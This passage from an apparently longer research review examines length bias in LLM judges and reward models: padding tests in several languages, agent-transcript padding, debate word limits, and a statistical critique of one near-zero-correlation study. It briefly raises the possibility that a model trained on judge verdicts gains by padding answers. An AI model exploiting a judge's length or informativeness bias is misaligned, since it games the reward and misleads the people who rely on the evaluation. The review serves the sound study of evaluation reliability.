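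But the same instructions produced very different length ratios. These are the average lengths of the correct answers, in tokens and without special formatting:

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 8.8 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 6.9 |
| Math | 319 | 500 | 1.6 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 1.2 |

If a reward model reacted more strongly to detail in chat than in code, the difference in length ratios alone could explain it. The edits also differ in how much information they remove. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones. Cutting a chat answer to a ninth of its length inevitably loses information, while cutting a program's explanation by a fifth may lose very little.

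The benchmark's headline figures also mix length with formatting, because only one of the three style combinations behind each figure differs in length alone. On Hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and on Easy pairs the correct answer does. Wang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.6% on Easy pairs and 42.4% on Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. When they gave some training pairs more weight and others less, accuracy rose to 56.6% on Hard pairs and fell to 73.6% on Easy ones. The tasks and the starting model were the same, so training data alone can change how much a reward model relies on style.

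Soumik tested five prompted judges with the same kind of edit on every task, but used only ten pairs for each kind of question. For a judge that never declares a tie, a signed bias score from ten pairs has a margin of error of about ±0.6, so only a very large difference between tasks would be detectable.

### Languages

*BabelJudge*'s length test used repeated sentences, which operate in much the same way in any language. *BabelJudge* applied it to a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The test took ten answers in each language, padded them at two severity settings and showed each pair in both orders, for 40 judgments per language:

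| Language | Judge chose the padded answer | Judge chose the worse answer, across all five kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 18.5% |
| Hindi | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16.5% |
| Arabic | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 23.0% |
| Swahili | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 34.0% |

The last column, which excludes ties, shows that the judge's difficulty with Swahili was mostly unrelated to length, since padding misled it less often than the other edits did. The pattern is reversed in Hindi, and *BabelJudge* concludes that padding is significantly more likely to mislead the judge in Hindi than in English.

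The data are too limited to conclude that the effect depends on language. Even if all 80 English and Hindi judgments were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. They are not independent, because each answer accounts for four of them. The ten Hindi failures could come from as few as three answers, and the three English failures from one.

The two severity settings may not even differ. The published formula for a severity of s is:

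repeated sentences = ⌈ s × (0.5 + s) ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The study's severities of 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.24 and 0.66, which both round up to 1. Every padded answer therefore gained exactly one sentence, unless the code does something the printed formula leaves out.

Repeating one sentence lengthens a short answer proportionally more than a long one. Each language had a separate sample of answers, so the proportional increase may have differed between languages. Punctuation could also contribute, because Hindi normally ends a sentence with a vertical stroke instead of a full stop. A program that failed to recognize the stroke might treat a whole answer as one sentence and repeat all of it. Reporting the length ratio for each language would show whether the increases differed.

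A judge's verdicts can also vary between languages for reasons other than length. Fu and Liu, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A comparison of length bias across languages therefore needs unpadded pairs in each language as a baseline.

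The translation study is a better-controlled comparison, because its passages came from the same collection of English documents and were treated the same way in all ten languages. The effect had the same direction in every language. MetricX-24 scored five passages lower than one in most documents, ranging from 69% in Arabic to 91% in Japanese. The true gap is probably smaller, since these are the extremes of ten languages with about 50 documents each. The comparison also covers only growing documents, and MetricX-24 is a trained metric.

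### Agent transcripts

Judges increasingly evaluate agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a search engine or a calendar. The judge reads a transcript of those steps and might take a longer transcript as a sign of more thorough work.

*BabelJudge* defines a test for this. It appends redundant repeated steps to a correct transcript and measures how often the judge prefers the padded version:

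trajectory-length bias = padded transcripts preferred / judgments of padded pairs

But it reports no results for this or any of its other agent tests. The example tasks are handmade demonstrations, and larger ones would need a check that the original transcripts are correct.

*Judge Reliability Harness* reports results for agent transcripts, but its edits to them make the agent break or follow the rules it is being judged on. These edits test whether a judge notices a change in behavior, and none of them changes only length.

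Repeating steps may also be a poor way to pad a transcript, because each step is an action. Some repeats may be sensible, such as checking again that a file has been saved, but sending the same email twice is a mistake. An experimenter could instead lengthen only the agent's written reasoning. *BabelJudge*'s software can already show a judge either the full transcript or just the tool calls, so the experimenter could confirm that the original and padded transcripts contain identical actions.

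## Do the results carry over to answers that nobody has altered?

It is not yet clear that the results carry over to unaltered answers. Judges usually favor longer unaltered answers, but those answers also differ in content, and people often favor them too. Most experiments so far used edited text that chatbots would rarely write. A judge that gives an answer a lower score for repeating its last sentence might still reward ordinary wordiness, and one that rewards fluent padding might still score naturally long answers fairly.

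### What wordy answers look like

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured the natural wordiness of 76 models. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a simple factual question or a request for a one-line command. For each prompt, they also wrote the shortest correct and clear reply, then counted how many extra characters each model produced. The typical excess varied about tenfold between models. The extra text included restatements of the prompt, generic caveats, stock openings and unrequested explanations.

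Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. *BabelJudge* would pad the answer by repeating "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A chatbot is more likely to write something like this (invented) reply:

> Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra. Many people expect it to be Sydney, but Canberra was built specifically to be the capital.

The opening is padding, but some readers would want the last sentence. A judge's reaction to the repeated sentence is weak evidence of how it would treat this mixture.

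The length of an unaltered answer can also be a sign of error or uncertainty. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier research in which wordy answers were often less accurate and came from models that were less certain. Experiments that lengthen a fixed answer do not reproduce that link.

### Asking for brief or detailed answers

One way to get natural answers of different lengths is to ask for them. Dubois and colleagues told six models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. A version of GPT-4 Turbo then compared the answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. These are the win rates:

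| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The first row is the easiest to interpret because it compares GPT-4 Turbo's answers with its own ordinary answers to the same questions. Only the instruction about length differed.

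But that instruction also changes an answer's content. A model adds examples, reasons and exceptions when asked for detail, and leaves out useful but unnecessary information when asked to be concise. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that concise and detailed answers contain different amounts of information, and that win rates tend to rise with the amount. The rise from 22.9% to 64.3% may therefore reflect both length bias and a justified preference for more informative answers.

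The other rows suggest that content mattered. Switching from the concise to the detailed prompt multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's odds of winning by about six, but Alpaca 7B's by only 1.5. If the judge had rewarded length alone, and both models had lengthened their answers by similar amounts, their odds should have risen by similar factors. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, had more to add that was worth reading. Alpaca may also have written little more when asked for detail.

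After Dubois and colleagues adjusted for length, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. But the adjustment also removes credit for any content that comes with length, so this narrow range doesn't show that length bias caused most of the original difference. In one of their stress tests, they cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness rather than to the missing content. An added safeguard reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

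### Setting word limits

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could not read the story and relied on the arguments and on quotations that a program had checked. One way of improving the arguments also made them longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether debaters were winning because of better arguments or longer ones.

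Khan and colleagues told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament over 291 questions. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with the word count, and the researchers concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

The ratings alone don't establish that the judge prefers length itself. A debater with 300 words can quote more of the story and answer more of its opponent's points, which might also persuade a fair judge. The published ratings for this test combine debates in which the model defended the correct answer with those in which it defended the wrong one. Separate ratings, which Khan and colleagues calculated for their main tournament, would be more informative, because extra evidence should help the correct side more, whereas a preference for length should help both.

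The models also missed their length targets, and Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words too many. For the main debates, Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

*JudgmentBench* used regenerated text to separate the effects of length and quality on human readers rather than model judges. In its original pairs, people chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but that output was almost always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the better ones, and 12 people made 300 comparisons. The findings are compatible with readers responding more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was. But the researchers acknowledge that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and that regenerating them may have changed their quality in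 other ways.

### Comparing judges with people

Other studies leave the answers unaltered and look for a statistical link between length and verdict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers, comparing answers to the same question rated by the same judge. It adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared in the prompt. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more on a rubric. In simulated six-turn conversations, an answer twice as long ranked 3.00 places higher.

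These adjustments rule out the explanation that better models write more, but a model's longer answers may still be more thorough than its shorter ones. This matters in medicine, where a brief answer may omit a warning.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three native speakers and GPT-4 judge each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suggest that very long answers in these languages may contain gibberish.

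On these pairs, GPT-4 showed no more preference for length than people did. That is reassuring if the judge is meant to reproduce human verdicts, but people may share the bias. GPT-4 and people can also disagree about individual pairs even when their overall rates are similar. When the annotators found invented content in both answers, they still picked a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. A judge that misses invented content could give a long answer credit for sentences that a careful reader would mark down.

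*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a test of questions about software projects, compares scores rather than choices. It subtracted the human score for each answer from the model judges' score and found that the difference rose with length. The correlation was 0.179, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation. Grouping the answers by length reveals a less regular pattern:

| Answer length | Average judge score minus human score |
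|---|---|
| Under 100 words | −4.85 |
| 100 to 300 words | −1.16 |
| Over 300 words | −3.06 |

The judges rated answers of every length lower than people did, and the gap was smallest for answers of medium length. The gap did not shrink steadily as answers got longer, although a single correlation would suggest that it did.

Another approach is to look only at pairs already rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for judges of spoken answers, and every judge it tested favored the longer one. This comes closer to holding quality constant, but ratings contain errors. If longer answers are usually better, the longer answer will actually be better in some of the ties, and even a perfect judge would tend to favor longer answers. The effect on rankings was small. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the judges' ranking of systems still correlated above 0.9 with the reference ranking.

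### When the better answer is the shorter one

A judge with a length bias should do worse when the correct choice is the shorter answer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this with judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. Their measure is:

length gap = accuracy when the preferred answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

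Here "preferred" means preferred by people. They also calculated an informativeness gap by splitting the pairs according to which answer offered more detail. GPT-4o decided this from the text alone, and its choices matched human ones in more than 90% of a sample. These are the gaps on one benchmark, in percentage points:

| Judge | Length gap | Informativeness gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 59.0 |
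| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 26.7 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 25.8 | 47.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 19.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9 | 40.6 |

The length gap, which Saito and colleagues used in 2023, can be positive even for a perfect judge if the human labels contain errors. Zou and colleagues corrected labeling errors by hand, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

The difference between judges is more reliable, because all of them were measured against the same labels. GPT-4o's length gap was more than three times Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The order was reversed on Soumik's edited answers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at +0.24 and GPT-4o at −0.04. Questions about images may explain part of this reversal, but a judge that looks unbiased on edited text can have a large length gap elsewhere.

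A preference for more informative answers may explain why. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, and the other invents a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% when the more informative answer was the right choice and 26.3% when it was the wrong one.

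Zou and colleagues then had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair, without adding information, until the two were within five words of each other. With GPT-4o as the judge, the informativeness gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Some of the fall could come from the rewriting or from excluding pairs whose lengths still didn't match. Most of the gap remained, so length explains at most a minor part of it.

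Padding experiments lengthen answers without adding claims, so they can't detect a judge that rewards extra claims without checking them. Such a judge could pass every padding test and still favor long, inaccurate answers in practice.

Borisov and colleagues describe a study by Chiang and Lee that found a similar problem with math questions containing their own answers. GPT-4 tended to prefer long solutions full of needless calculation, even when the long solution was wrong and the short one was right. Better content can't explain a preference for wrong solutions, though the calculations may have swayed GPT-4 by looking thorough.

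### Correlations near zero in 21 judges

The strongest evidence against a length bias on unedited answers comes from *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes. In March and April 2026, they had 21 judges compare unedited answers from MT-Bench. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length (answer A minus answer B). The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini.

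Norman and colleagues take this as a sign that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two model generations. They recommend that developers stop treating it as a priority when they validate judges with standard pairwise prompts. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure of length, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared for other prompts or tasks. They also turned off or restricted reasoning in models that could reason before answering.

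A fair judge can have a nonzero score on this measure. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, however much longer it is, and the length differences follow a bell curve, a perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.16. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.0103 means the judge chose the longer answer in only 50.6% of pairs.

That would be surprising for ordinary answers. In public preference datasets, people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with the human verdicts in 79% to 85% of the pairs that people had not called ties. If those people preferred longer answers, the judges' verdicts should show some of the same preference. Calculating the correlation for the human verdicts would show whether MT-Bench is unusual.

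By our own calculation, the values are also smaller than chance would normally produce. Each judge saw 2,391 pairs in both orders, which makes 4,782 verdicts. When two quantities are unrelated, the correlation in a sample of n typically differs from zero by about:

1 / √n = 1 / √4782 ≈ 0.014

Even if length had no influence, chance should have given about seven of the 21 judges a correlation above 0.014 or below -0.014, but none had one. This is less surprising given that the judges all saw the same pairs, so their correlations would tend to rise and fall together. But the two verdicts on each pair are not independent either, which should have made the correlations more scattered.

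An error in recording the data could explain such small numbers. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and one pair has answers of 200 and 100 words. When the answers swap places, both the verdict and the length difference should change sign:

| Order | Verdict | Correct length difference | Difference if not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | A (+1) | +100 | +100 |
| Longer answer second | B (−1) | −100 | +100 |

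With the correct differences, the verdict and the length difference have the same sign in both rows, so the correlation is strongly positive. If the analysis keeps the original length difference after the swap, the two rows cancel and the correlation is exactly zero, even though this judge has the strongest possible length bias. The correlation is also zero if the analysis updates the lengths but translates the verdicts back to the original labels.

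The paper and its appendix don't specify how the analysis recorded lengths, verdicts and ties after the swap. With either mistake, only pairs on which the judge contradicted itself would affect the result. A judge that contradicted itself on 10% of pairs would typically have a correlation of about √(0.10 / 2391), or 0.006. The median judge in the study changed its verdict on 9% of pairs, and most of the published correlations are below 0.005. They are therefore about the size that either mistake would produce, but this doesn't prove that anyone made one. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, so other researchers will be able to check.

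The study attributes its measure, a plain correlation, to Dubois and colleagues, but they used a regression that also accounts for the model and the question. A plain correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effects of the model and the question.

Norman and colleagues also tested all five of the judges in Soumik's experiment:

| Judge | Signed bias score on expanded answers | Correlation on unedited answers |
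|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two judges with the lowest bias scores have the highest correlations. The correlations are too close together for their order to mean anything, but they clearly don't reproduce the large differences that Soumik found.

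### Two numbers for the MiniMax models

MiniMax M2.7 had a correlation of 0.0004, while Yang and colleagues reported a bias of about 0.13 for MiniMax models when they added a fixed string of padding to answers. Both results can be correct because the correlation measures whether longer answers win more often among answers that differ in many ways, while the padding test measures whether adding text changes how well the same answer does.

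If the 0.13 is a flip rate, it also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Of the 13 verdicts in every 100 that changed, seven might have moved towards the padded answer and six away from it.

A judge could consistently penalize padding and still have a correlation of zero on natural answers, if the penalty offset the extra merit of longer ones. So a developer can't use the padding result to determine whether a leaderboard favors wordy systems, or the correlation to determine whether a model trained on the judge's verdicts would gain by padding its answers.
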